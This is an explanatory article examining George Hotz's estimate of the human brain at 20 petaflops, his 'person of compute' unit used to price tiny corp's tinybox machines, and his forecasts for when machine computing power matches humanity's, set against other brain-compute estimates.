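# George Hotz on intelligence as computing power: the 20-petaflop brain, the "person of compute" and his AI forecasts

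## Who George Hotz is and why he puts the brain at 20 petaflops

George Hotz is an American programmer and entrepreneur who compares machines with people by their computing power. He puts one human brain at 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion arithmetic operations per second, and calls this "a person of compute". He uses this unit to measure AI systems, to explain why his company sells computers and to estimate how long machines will take to catch up with humanity.

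Hotz, born in 1989 and known online as geohot, first drew attention as a hacker. According to Stephen Walker's glossary entry *George Hotz*, he was the first person to unlock the iPhone for use on other networks. A host of Latent Space's 2023 podcast interview *Commoditizing the Petaflop* recalled that Hotz traded that phone for a Nissan 350Z and three new iPhones. He then broke the protections of Sony's PlayStation 3, and Sony sued him. In 2015 he founded comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems for ordinary cars. In October 2020 he began tinygrad, a deliberately small software framework for building and running neural networks. Tiny corp, the company he set up around it, sells computers for AI work.

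### Computing power as a measure

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measure an amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which Hotz writes as "FLOPS", measure a computer's speed. A teraflop is 10^12 FLOP/s and a petaflop is 10^15.

These ratings depend on precision, the number of binary digits (bits) the chip uses for each number. A chip built for AI does several times more operations per second on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones, and 16 bits are enough for most neural networks. Hotz counts 16-bit operations. He equates 20 petaflops with 64 of Nvidia's A100 chips at 312 teraflops each, the A100's 16-bit rating.

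Neural networks use computation in two stages, training and inference. Training runs the network over a great deal of data, each time slightly adjusting its parameters, the large set of numbers that make up the network. Inference runs the finished network to get an answer. In the Latent Space interview, Hotz pointed out that running a network takes the same amount of computation whether its makers trained it for a day or a week, while running one with ten times the parameters takes about ten times as much. Training is measured as a total, in FLOP, and running a model at a given speed is measured as a rate, in FLOP/s. The 20 petaflops is Hotz's estimate of the rate for a working brain, and doesn't include the computation that went into producing that brain.

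Hotz thinks the comparison is worthwhile because of his view of how AI advances. When Latent Space asked him what people get wrong about the path to general AI, he pointed to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It argues that general methods that use ever more computing power eventually beat methods that build in researchers' own knowledge of a problem. Hotz said "you actually just have to believe it." He credited OpenAI with leading the field on the thesis that "compute is all you need", but thought it was an open question how long the thesis would hold.

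### Where the 20 petaflops come from

In a May 2023 blog post about tiny corp's funding, Hotz wrote, "The human brain has about 20 PFLOPS of compute," and added that he had written about this in various earlier posts. In one of them, *A Person of Compute* (April 2023), he defines a person of compute as 20 petaflops. He doesn't derive the number in either post.

The number itself is much older. It matches exactly an estimate that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay of 2001. Kurzweil assumed that the brain does most of its calculating at the connections between neurons, and multiplied three quantities:

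- 100 billion neurons (10^11)
- 1,000 connections per neuron (10^3), which makes 10^14 connections in all
- 200 calculations per second at each connection (2 × 10^2)

The product is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Others had converted this to petaflops well before Hotz. Chris Westbury (2014), for example, gave Kurzweil's estimate as 20 petaFLOPS on his blog. Like Kurzweil, Hotz also goes from the computing power of one brain to that of the whole human race. He most likely adopted Kurzweil's number, directly or second-hand, as a standard value.

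By "calculations", Kurzweil meant simple updates to a connection in a neural network, which he thought would cost at least 100 times less than calculations on a conventional processor of the day. Hotz's unit counts each one as a full 16-bit operation on a graphics chip, which may overstate the computing power needed. Modern practice could raise the number, though, because one connection in an artificial network takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition.

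Kurzweil called his estimate "conservatively high" and did not think its precision mattered much. If computing power grows exponentially, an error of several orders of magnitude shifts the forecast by relatively few years. A thousandfold error is about ten doublings, which take ten years if computing power doubles annually and twenty if it doubles every two years.

Kurzweil has since changed the number more than once. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he took 10^16 calculations per second as enough to reproduce what each brain region does, and 10^19 as what it would take to simulate the nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection. His 2024 book gives a lower figure of 10^14, according to a blogger's review, *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024). In a Science Friday interview about the same book, he put what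 human beings can do at about a trillion (10^12) calculations per second. It is hard to know how much weight to give a spoken remark, but even the 10^14 in the review is 200 times smaller than Hotz's figure.

### The sum with measured firing rates

The weak factor in Kurzweil's product is the 200. Neurons signal by firing brief electrical spikes, and a connection carries a signal only when the neuron behind it fires. Some neurons can reach 200 spikes per second in a burst, but the average is far lower. AI Impacts, in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, estimates it at 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. With those rates and Kurzweil's other two factors, the product is between 10^13 and 2 × 10^14, or 10 to 200 teraflops. That is 100 to 2,000 times less than 20 petaflops.

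The number of synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, is also uncertain, but correcting it changes the estimate less. Kurzweil used 100 trillion, while AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, used 180 to 320 trillion. AI Impacts estimated that 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 spikes arrive at synapses each second.

Nir Shavit, a computer scientist at MIT, reached an even smaller number in lecture slides on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He assumed 16 billion cortical neurons, each firing 0.16 times per second. Each neuron has about 7,000 synapses, but he counted them as 700 separate connections because one neuron often contacts another at several points. Multiplying these gives about 2 trillion operations per second, less than the 5 trillion he gave for an iPhone. The estimate leaves out the cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons,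 and counts each signal as one operation.

The 200 is defensible if it describes a machine that recalculates every connection every five milliseconds, or 200 times per second, whether or not a spike arrives. On that reading, Kurzweil's number measures the computation needed to run the brain's network on hardware that cannot skip inactive connections, not the computation the brain itself does.

Walker describes an online discussion, apparently on X, in which Hotz supposedly derived a far lower figure from the brain's power consumption. By this argument, a brain drawing 20 watts can power 81 million neuron firings per second. Each firing reaches 1,000 other neurons and takes two operations for each, or 2,000 FLOP. The total is 162 billion FLOP/s, or 162 gigaflops, about 120,000 times below the "classic" 20 petaflops.

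Walker's attribution is unconfirmed. Walker also names the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as having questioned Hotz's unit and its assumptions, and a calculation that shrinks the unit so drastically would be at least as plausible from a critic as from its inventor. The multiplication is correct, but the starting figure of 81 million firings per second is too low. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it means that a typical neuron fires once in about twenty minutes. At the average rates given by AI Impacts, the brain produces between 10 billion and 200 billion firings per second, 120 to 2,500 times as many. The calculation probably assumes too much energy per firing. Twenty watts divided by 81 million firings per second is a quarter of a microjoule per firing, whereas the measured rates leave at most 0.1 to 2 nanojoules. With those rates, the same method yields 20 to 400 teraflops.

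Estimates that start from energy are not always tiny. Ralph Merkle, in *Brain limits*, proposed measuring the brain by the total distance its nerve impulses can travel each second, since sending an impulse along a nerve fibre uses a measurable amount of energy. He also gave the usual estimate based on synapses. He assumed about 10^15 synapses, each working about ten times per second, which gives 10^16 operations per second, half of Hotz's figure.

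### Other estimates of the brain

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the most thorough study of the question, which he wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain* (2020), he tried four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does.

His mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its performance, and Kurzweil's product is a crude version of it. The functional method takes a piece of the brain whose job existing software can roughly do, such as part of the visual system, and scales up from the computation that software uses. The limit method uses physics to set a ceiling. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a 20-watt brain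 can erase no more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each FLOP is assumed to erase at least one bit, the brain can perform no more than that many FLOPs per second. The communication method derives a bound from how much information the brain can move internally.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. His central figure is a twentieth of Hotz's, but 20 petaflops is well within his range of uncertainty. Carlsmith compared these numbers with the hardware of 2020: a V100, an Nvidia chip costing about $10,000, ran at up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10^17. Fugaku was therefore equivalent to about 20 brains by Hotz's figure and 400 by Carlsmith's.

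Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, used a method similar to the functional method in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He compared narrow AI systems with the patches of brain that do similar work and inferred that the brain's "basic functional capacity" is below one petaflop. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists this estimate alongside much larger ones by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who in 2008 asked what it would take to emulate a brain in software. Their estimates depend on how detailed the emulation must be: 10^18 FLOP/s for a model of individual neurons and their spikes, 10^22 for one that follows the electrical behaviour inside each neuron, and 10^25 for one that also tracks the chemistry of the cells. Participants at their workshop thought these three levels the most plausible. The full list, reproduced in the forum post *Is it a coincidence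 that GPT-3 requires roughly the same…*, ranges from 10^15 for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10^43 for one of the random behaviour of single molecules.

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, also arrived at a high figure, at least 10^21 FLOP/s. Dettmers (2015) matched each stage of the brain's electrical and biochemical signalling to the operations of a convolutional network, the type of neural network then standard for recognising images. From this estimate he concluded that a technological singularity is unlikely this century. Steven Byrnes, in *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* (2021), agreed that brain-like algorithms take a lot of computation to run on present computers but rejected the estimate. He reported that Dettmers still stood by his post and had since come to believe that general AI is physically impossible on classical computers. Byrnes's own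 expectation is close to Drexler's. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what human-level AI needs and thinks a single gaming graphics card would probably be enough.

| Estimate | What it measures | FLOP/s | Relative to 20 petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum reported by Walker | Firings that 20 watts can supposedly pay for | 1.6 × 10^11 | 1/120,000 |
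| Shavit | Signals between cortical neurons | 2 × 10^12 | 1/10,000 |
| Kurzweil's sum at average firing rates | Signals across all connections | 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 | 1/2,000 to 1/100 |
| Drexler | Matching the brain's functions | under 10^15 | under 1/20 |
| Carlsmith | Matching the brain at its tasks | 10^15 (more likely than not enough) | 1/20 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 200 calculations per second per connection | 2 × 10^16 | 1 |
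| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulating neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 50 |
| Dettmers | Signalling in biological detail | at least 10^21 | at least 50,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulating the cells' chemistry | 10^25 | 500 million |

Much of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Emulation estimates cover the computing power needed to copy the brain's mechanism, including any parts that don't contribute to thinking, while Carlsmith and Drexler estimate only what is needed to match its results. Hotz wants to know how much useful work a machine can do, so Carlsmith's and Drexler's estimates are the relevant ones, and by their standard 20 petaflops is a high figure for the brain.

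### Operations, hardware and software

Many critics doubt that the brain can be rated in FLOP/s at all. A reader of the AI Impacts page argued that neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic, and that the number of operations needed to simulate something is a poor guide to how much it computes. In the reader's example, simulating a few large molecules and the smaller ones around them takes an enormous number of operations, while a modest processor can perfectly imitate a Z80, a simple computer chip from the 1970s. Yet the Z80 does more meaningful computation than the molecules.

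Carlsmith's framing partly answers this objection. It requires only that some program on some computer could do the brain's work at a certain speed, not that the brain itself does floating-point arithmetic. Shavit made the same point in his slides with the phrase "flops are flops are flops", meaning that silicon can reproduce a function without copying the parallel layout of neural tissue.

A narrower version of the complaint, which is harder to dismiss, is that a graphics chip reaches its advertised speed only on dense matrix multiplication, meaning multiplying large, full grids of numbers. Brain activity is sparse, with most neurons silent at any moment, and chips handle scattered signals badly. In the comments on Byrnes's article, one participant called it uncontroversial that the brain runs a larger, sparser version of the circuit that a language model runs densely. A reply listed researchers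 who would dispute that, including Josh Tenenbaum and Jeff Hawkins. If they are right, there is no fixed rate for converting brain operations into chip operations.

AI Impacts tried to avoid the problem by using a different benchmark, traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a computer can follow links in a large network. A small sample of supercomputers had roughly 500 FLOP/s of rated speed for each link followed per second. Applying that ratio to the brain's 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 signals per second gives between 9 × 10^15 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Hotz's 2 × 10^16 is near the bottom of this range. Realistic firing rates lower Kurzweil's product by a factor of hundreds, and the inefficiency of computers at brain-like traffic raises it by about as much, so the agreement may be luck. AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains and supercomputers share the ratio, and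 a program that did the brain's work in a dense form would avoid the inefficiency.

Kurzweil conceded from the start that a computer as fast as the brain does nothing intelligent without suitable software. He called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and in *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge, he said that without the software you have only "an extremely fast calculator". He proposed copying the brain's design. He predicted that scanners would improve exponentially along with computers, and that within 30 years researchers would have a complete map of the brain and mathematical models of how each region works.

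Developers made language models by training large networks on text rather than by mapping a brain, and the training produced the program. This is the best answer Hotz's position has to the software objection. It applies Sutton's lesson that, with enough computing power and a general learning method, nobody has to write the software of intelligence by hand. Hotz himself underestimated how far this approach would go. He told Latent Space that he had expected real limits to how good "autocomplete" could get.

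The answer changes which quantity matters, however. If training supplies the software, making a fast machine capable depends on the total computation needed for training, and a brain's running speed does not give that total. Carlsmith warned in 2020 that creating and training such systems was a substantial challenge beyond building computers able to run them. Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which starts from Carlsmith's estimate, is largely an attempt to work out the training total.

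## The "person of compute" and how it is used to sell tiny corp's machines

Hotz described the hardware needed for his 20 petaflops, or one "person of compute", on the geohot blog in April 2023. It takes 64 A100 chips, which fill a single tall rack and draw about 30 kilowatts, 1,500 times as much as a 20-watt brain.

Hotz measured other computers against this rack. He rated a desktop of the time at about 50 teraflops, a 400th of a person, and called it "a mouse of compute". Google claimed to have a 9-exaflop computer, equal to 450 people. For larger amounts he added two units, the Tampa and the Humanity. He put the cost of the International Space Station, the most expensive thing humanity has built, at $100 billion. At his price of $250,000 each, that would buy 400,000 persons of compute, about the population of Tampa, Florida. This amount is a Tampa, or 8 × 10^21 operations per second. A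 Humanity is 20,000 Tampas, which is 8 billion people or 1.6 × 10^26 operations per second.

Hotz thought one Tampa was the most anyone could hope to build in 2023. He expected the units to make sense for about ten years, while AI systems stayed near human scale.

### LLaMA and GPT-4 in person-years

A person-year is the work one person of compute does in a year, up to 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Because the machine runs day and night, a person-year has 8,766 hours, more than four times the hours in a year of full-time work.

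Hotz's worked example is the largest version of LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in February 2023:

- Meta's cluster had 2,048 A100s at 312 teraflops each, or 639 petaflops. That is 32 people.
- Training took about 1 million chip-hours. Spread over 2,048 chips, this is about 500 hours, or three weeks.
- 32 people for 500 hours is 16,000 person-hours, or 1.8 person-years. Hotz rounded this to 2.

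Hotz estimated GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 100 person-years, but did not show his calculation. OpenAI had not published the size of the training run, and Hotz told Latent Space that he knew less about how OpenAI had trained the model.

The LLaMA figure assumes the chips ran at their rated speed, but chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. A common rule of thumb puts the actual number of operations at six per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Meta trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.9 person-years, so the chips achieved about half their rated speed.

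The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 33 person-years, which is a third of Hotz's figure of 100. If his figure also measures capacity, the two numbers are compatible, because a utilisation of one third is plausible for a run of that size. GPT-4 took 50 times as much computation as LLaMA by Hotz's count and 38 times by the corrected one. Hotz's figures are therefore reasonably good for comparing training runs, but they overstate the computation done in each by a factor of two or three.

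### The pitch

Hotz used the unit in a sales argument in May 2023, when he announced tiny corp's funding on the geohot blog. He wrote that most people cannot afford 20 petaflops and that a few large organisations may come to control most of the world's computing power. He did not want the old line "there's a world market for maybe five computers" to come true. Tiny corp's goal was "to commoditize the petaflop".

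Hotz told Latent Space that he decided to start tiny corp after seeing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appear before Congress. He feared that the US government might nationalise Nvidia or restrict access to AI chips, and he wanted to make this structurally impossible. This fear is connected to his view of AI risk. He thinks people misstate the alignment problem when they ask whether a computer is aligned with the company that owns it. He worries instead about whether that company, or a government, is aligned with everyone else.

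A commodity is a good that buyers can get from any supplier without caring which. In *the tiny corp*, his pitch deck for the company, Hotz gave cryptocurrency-mining machines as an example because their speed per watt and per dollar describe them completely. AI chips were not commodities. A petaflop from AMD was worth less than one from Nvidia because AMD's software was much worse. Hotz reported that AMD's driver crashed about half the time when he ran a program with a second card installed.

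His solution was tinygrad, which breaks every neural network down into about a dozen basic operations, so programmers have little to write when adding support for a new chip. With working software, tiny corp could build computers from AMD's cheap gaming cards and sell them at a profit. The deck compared one A100, at $10,450, with ten Radeon RX 7900 XTX cards, which together cost $9,990. The ten cards had four times the rated speed and six times the memory, but drew almost nine times the power. Hotz still considered them more than three times better value after counting the rest of the machine and three years of running costs. He planned to design chips later, and eventually to build factories to make them.

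### What a person costs

In 2023 Hotz gave three prices for one person of compute: $250,000 "on a tight budget", about $1 million to buy and $100 an hour to rent. These are prices for different things, which is why they look inconsistent.

The $1 million is for data-centre hardware. Latent Space put 64 A100s at $640,000 to $1 million, not counting the computers around them. Renting at $100 an hour costs about $877,000 a year, so a buyer who keeps the rack busy recovers the $1 million in about 14 months, ignoring electricity. At the same rate, LLaMA's million chip-hours would have cost $1.6 million, and GPT-4's 100 person-years would have cost $88 million.

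Hotz did not explain the $250,000 price, but it is consistent with using gaming cards. Radeon cards at $999 for 123 teraflops each would provide 20 petaflops for about $163,000, leaving $87,000 for everything else. His driver-assistance company, comma.ai, had spent about half a million dollars on a cluster of "a person and a half", or $333,000 per person, and Hotz thought a custom design could have halved the cost.

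The first tinybox had six of the Radeon cards, was rated at 738 teraflops and sold for $15,000. Twenty-seven of them make one person of compute and cost $405,000. According to Tom's Hardware's *TinyBox packs a punch with six of AMD's fastest gaming GPUs*, each box cost tiny corp about $10,000 to make, so 27 cost it about $270,000, close to Hotz's tight budget. Tiny corp had 583 preorders by then, which would have amounted to fewer than 22 people of compute, less than Meta's LLaMA cluster.

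The power needed is less certain. Tiny corp first announced a 1,600-watt machine that would plug into one wall outlet, or 43 kilowatts for 27 boxes. But six cards at 350 watts each exceed that limit. Hotz planned to limit their power, and said that a graphics card on half power keeps about 80% of its performance. At 80%, a person takes 34 boxes and costs about $510,000. The later specification that TweakTown reported had two 1,500-watt supplies on two outlets, or up to 81 kilowatts for 27 boxes. Either way, a person made of tinyboxes was much cheaper to buy than a rack of A100s but used considerably more electricity.

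Tiny corp later added a "green" tinybox with Nvidia cards, and then an eight-card version described in Tom's Hardware's *AI accelerator Tinybox Pro goes up for preorder for $40,000*. Both cost more per petaflop than the AMD machine, whose driver quality tiny corp itself listed as "Mediocre". By April 2026, tiny corp was offering new red and green models on its website and had announced a far larger machine, the Exabox.

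| Machine | Rated 16-bit speed | Price | Price per person of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack of 64 A100s, 2023 | 20 petaflops | about $1 million | about $1 million |
| First tinybox (AMD) | 0.738 petaflops | $15,000 | $407,000 |
| First green tinybox (Nvidia) | 0.991 petaflops | $25,000 | $505,000 |
| Tinybox Pro, 2024 | 1.36 petaflops | $40,000 | $588,000 |
| Red v2, April 2026 | 0.778 petaflops | $12,000 | $308,000 |
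| Green v2, April 2026 | 3.086 petaflops | $65,000 | $421,000 |
| Exabox, due 2027 | about 1,000 petaflops | about $10 million | about $200,000 |

The Exabox is the size of a 20-foot shipping container and weighs 20,000 pounds. The version on the website has 720 AMD chips, a 600-kilowatt power supply and a rating of about 1 exaflop. That rating is for 16-bit multiplication with the sums kept in 32 bits, as is the A100's rating of 312 teraflops. At 20 petaflops per person, the Exabox provides the compute of about 50 people, at $200,000 and 12 kilowatts per person.

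That is 80% below the $1 million of 2023, but only 20% below the tight budget of $250,000. The $1 million is the fairer comparison, because the Exabox is a complete machine with fast links between its chips, while the $250,000 was close to the minimum for parts. Tiny corp has not delivered an Exabox yet. According to Phoronix's *Tiny Corp begins accepting pre-orders for their $10M Exabox*, buyers can reserve one with a refundable $100,000 deposit, and tiny corp plans the first shipments for the second or third quarter of 2027.

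Tiny corp raised some prices and lowered others in autumn 2026. Udinmwen (2026), in *Tinybox pairs an older 32-core EPYC processor with DDR4 memory*, reported a four-card AMD model at $11,000, slightly less than in April. Two weeks later, Amir (2026), in *You can't currently order a Tinybox with Nvidia GPUs*, reported that a six-card AMD model had gone up by $3,000. In November tiny corp sold out of a $60,000 machine with four refurbished MI300X chips, AMD's data-centre model, in three days. AMD rates each chip at about 1.3 petaflops, so the machine cost about $230,000 per person of compute, one of the lowest prices yet. Amir (2026), in *Tiny Corp's refurbished MI300X tinybox packs 768GB of HBM*, reported that the price then rose by $29,000, which makes it about $340,000 per person. That month, customers using tinygrad's product page, *the new tinybox*, started with a computer without graphics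 cards and chose up to four.

### A zettaflop of one's own

Hotz wants far more than one person of compute for himself. In a January 2026 blog post, *Will I ever own a zettaflop?*, he imagines what he would do with 10^21 FLOP/s. A reader quoted the passage when surprisetalk (2026) shared the post on Hacker News that April. Hotz equates that much compute with a million copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and with "50,000 people working for you, all aligned with you". He could "spend a human year in 10 minutes" and have them search every book in history, solve mathematics problems, write novels and rework a piece of code until it was perfect.

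The arithmetic is right. A zettaflop divided by 20 petaflops is 50,000, and a year divided by 50,000 is ten and a half minutes. That speed applies only to work that 50,000 workers can do in parallel, because adding workers does not help when each step depends on the one before.

If a zettaflop runs a million Claudes, each Claude uses one petaflop, so one person of compute (20 petaflops) runs 20 Claudes. Hotz can therefore count the workforce in persons of compute or in Claudes, and the second count is 20 times larger.

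A zettaflop of Exaboxes would take 1,000 containers, cost $10 billion and use 600 megawatts. The price mentioned in the Hacker News discussion is $30 million, or $600 per person. To reach it, the cost would have to fall 330-fold, which is between eight and nine halvings. Several readers objected to the resources such machines would use. One assumed 10 megawatts per zettaflop and calculated that giving everyone on Earth a zettaflop would take about half the solar power the planet receives.

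### What the rated speed leaves out

A machine's rated computing power can vary several times over depending on the numerical precision used. In January 2025 Nvidia announced a $3,000 desktop computer and advertised its speed on 4-bit numbers. Tiny corp called this "marketing", according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's $3,000 mini AI supercomputer draws scorn from Raja Koduri*. It counted 8-bit operations instead, and rated its own green tinybox at 4 petaflops. The same tinybox has 0.991 petaflops at 16 bits. That makes it a fifth of a person at 8 bits and about a twentieth at 16 bits, the precision Hotz usually uses.

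Utilisation matters as much when a buyer compares brands. Hotz wrote in 2023 that even a test program designed to max out AMD's cards reached only half their rated speed, and that real programs usually got about 25%. Meta got about half the rated speed from its A100s. At those rates, 27 tinyboxes deliver 5 useful petaflops for $405,000 and a rack of A100s delivers 10 for $1 million. The tinyboxes' price advantage per petaflop shrinks from a factor of 2.5 to about 1.2, and tiny corp needs better software to win it back. For the Exabox, tiny corp assumes 50% utilisation. According to Phoronix, the machine could then complete a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in ten weeks, which is consistent with half its rated speed.

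When a machine runs a model for one user, memory speed usually limits it long before arithmetic does, because the chips must read all the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA takes up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The first tinybox had 144 gigabytes of graphics memory and could read 5.76 terabytes per second, so it could produce at most 44 tokens per second. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the machine would do less than 6 teraflops of useful work, under 1% of its rating.

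A cloud company avoids most of this waste by serving many users in a batch, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each user. In 2023 Hotz told Latent Space that renting graphics chips in the cloud was far more expensive than running them at home. By February 2026 he had conceded the cloud's advantage for most uses. In *tiny corp's product*, geohot (2026) wrote that the cloud will win if everyone uses the same model with fixed parameters. He now argues for owning a tinybox on the grounds that it will learn from its owner by updating its parameters. Each owner would then run a different model, and batching would no longer help. He thinks this is many years away.

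The speed of the links between chips determines whether separate machines can act as one. Hotz gave speeds of 600 gigabytes per second between connected A100s, 60 inside a tinybox and about an eighth of a gigabyte over the internet. He estimated that a tinybox could train models of up to about 7 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the big clusters. Twenty-seven tinyboxes in 27 homes have the combined rated speed of one "person of compute", but Hotz doubted that scattered machines could train a model together. They could share the work of running a model, which needs much less communication.

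The unit also doesn't measure how good the model is. Hotz told Latent Space that improved training methods got much more out of the same amount of computation. A person of compute can therefore do more as models improve, even though it is still 20 petaflops.

One Hacker News reader made this the main objection to the zettaflop post, doubting that a million Claudes would write a better novel than a hundred, or even than one. The reader argued that a model can list and rank new ideas endlessly, but the results are lacklustre and more copies would not improve them. Another reader disagreed, saying that a few copies of Claude working together already do better than a single prompt. A third suggested having the machine build prototypes overnight and throw away those that failed. Hotz had expected something similar in 2023, when he wanted to see ten language models discuss an answer before giving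 it. He said no programmer types out a whole program and expects it to work the first time.

More copies help most where checking an answer is easier than finding it. A computer can run tests on code and check a formal proof, so a million attempts are worth making even if only one succeeds. Novels have no such test, and picking the best of a million drafts takes a very good reader. The objection is much stronger for the novels on Hotz's list than for the mathematics and the code.

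## What Hotz's figures imply for when machines catch up with people

In 2023 Hotz twice calculated how far machines were behind people. In April he compared a desktop computer with one brain, and in August he compared all the world's computers with all of humanity. The dates these calculations give for machines catching up are almost half a century apart.

### A desktop and one brain

In April 2023, Hotz rated a desktop at 1/400 of a person of compute, which is 8.6 doublings short of one person. He rounded this up to nine "Moores", after Moore's law, the long-standing pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that pace, a desktop would reach one person of compute 17 or 18 years later, in 2040 or 2041.

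Hotz supported the two-year pace with the speeds of four Nvidia gaming cards, which doubled every 2.1 years, from 11.3 teraflops in 2016 to 82.6 in 2022. He admitted that the last card "cheated a bit" by using a lot more power. These are 32-bit speeds, but a person of compute is measured in 16-bit operations. Nvidia rates the 2022 card, the RTX 4090, at 165 teraflops at 16 bits, twice its 32-bit speed. If the 50-teraflop desktop also runs twice as fast at 16 bits, the gap is a factor of 200 and closes in 2038.

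2038 is also Hotz's "lifelong estimate" for what most people would consider the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable. He gave the date in brackets beside the desktop calculation, but did not derive it from that or any other calculation. By his uncorrected figures, a desktop will have only about 40% of a person's computing power at the start of 2038. He said he liked the year because of a quirk of Unix computers. Many of them store the time as a 32-bit count of seconds since the start of 1970, and the count overflows in January 2038.

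Gaming cards have since fallen behind the two-year pace. Nvidia's next top model, the RTX 5090, came out in January 2025 with about 105 teraflops at 32 bits, only 27% more than the 4090. At 16 bits it reaches about 210 teraflops, roughly a hundredth of Hotz's 20-petaflop figure for a person.

### The ladder to a Humanity

Hotz then worked out when machines of various sizes would each equal a Humanity, the computing power of 8 billion people. The table compares his four waiting times, counted from 2023, with those that follow from his own starting points if computing power per dollar doubles every two years.

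| Machine | People of compute in 2023 | Doublings to a Humanity | Years at two per doubling | Hotz's years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that costs as much as the International Space Station | 400,000 | 14.3 | 29 | 24 |
| Google's largest | 450 | 24.1 | 48 | 44 |
| A normal cluster (here, the one Meta used for LLaMA) | 32 | 27.9 | 56 | 54 |
| A desktop | 1/400 | 41.5 | 83 | 66 |

The first three are off by five years or less. Hotz had used 24 years a few lines earlier for Google's lead over an eight-card machine, and he may have carried that number over. The 44-year figure repeats the error, because he seems to have added 20 years to the 24 for the difference in price between Google's computer and the space station.

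Hotz's last forecast, a Humanity of compute under the desk in 2089, is 17 years too early. His 66 years allow 33 doublings, which turn one person of compute into a Humanity. He therefore started from a machine that already had a person of compute, although he had just calculated that a desktop was almost nine doublings short of that. Counting from an actual desktop gives 2106. The 66 years do hold for someone who was willing to spend $250,000 on the first machine.

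### All machines and all people

The August calculation appeared on the geohot blog the day after Hotz debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Hotz estimated the computing power of all the world's machines at 2 zettaflops and that of all its people at 160,000 zettaflops, or one Humanity. The machines' total would have to double a little over 16 times to close that 80,000-fold gap. He thought the world added about half a zettaflop a year, so the total would double every four years. At that rate, sixteen doublings take 64 years, until 2087.

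The four-year doubling time is too long under Hotz's own assumptions. Adding half a zettaflop a year to 2 zettaflops doubles the total in four years if production stays flat, but Hotz assumed that production would grow in proportion to the total. At 25% growth a year, the total doubles every 3.1 years, and the 16 doublings end in about 2074.

The August forecast also conflicts with the ladder. If one machine that costs as much as the space station equals humanity by 2047, or by 2052 with the corrected calculation, all machines together cannot take until 2087. The ladder assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every two years. The world's total computing power would then double only every four years if annual spending on computers fell by about 16% a year.

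Hotz used the slow doubling to argue that the change would be manageable. The human population has never doubled in less than about 35 years, so by his figures machines multiply about ten times faster than people. The world economy doubles about every 23 years. He expected it to double every two years as machines take over the work, and called this "a very human approachable number". If the economy grew only as fast as his machines, it would double every four years.

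Hotz also assumed that people work together as well as machines do, calling the difference "a wash". In the debate, Yudkowsky agreed that humanity had more total computing power but called the comparison misleading because people combine their thinking so poorly. They argued over a 1999 chess match in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat a team of tens of thousands of people voting on moves over the internet. Hotz thought the team would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky replied that no group of humans, however well practised, could beat the chess program Stockfish 15. Stockfish runs on an ordinary computer, which by Hotz's measure has a small fraction of one person's computing power, so at least in chess, total computing power is a poor guide to who wins.

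### Why Hotz expects a slow rise

Part of Hotz's argument relies on the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Carlsmith used the same limit to set his ceiling on the brain's computing power. Hotz thinks the brain is close to the limit because evolution selected so hard for efficiency, and that brains didn't grow larger because they would have used too much energy. He put silicon at 10 to 10,000 times above the limit and expected chip makers to reach it soon. Reversible computing might get around the limit by not erasing bits, but he was unsure it would work.

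Hotz's own unit suggests otherwise, because a 20-watt brain performing 2 × 10^16 operations per second uses 10^-15 joules on each, about 340,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. In the debate, Yudkowsky estimated the gap at about six orders of magnitude and called Hotz's view biologically implausible. He has argued elsewhere that neurons waste energy by pumping thousands of ions back across their membranes after every spike.

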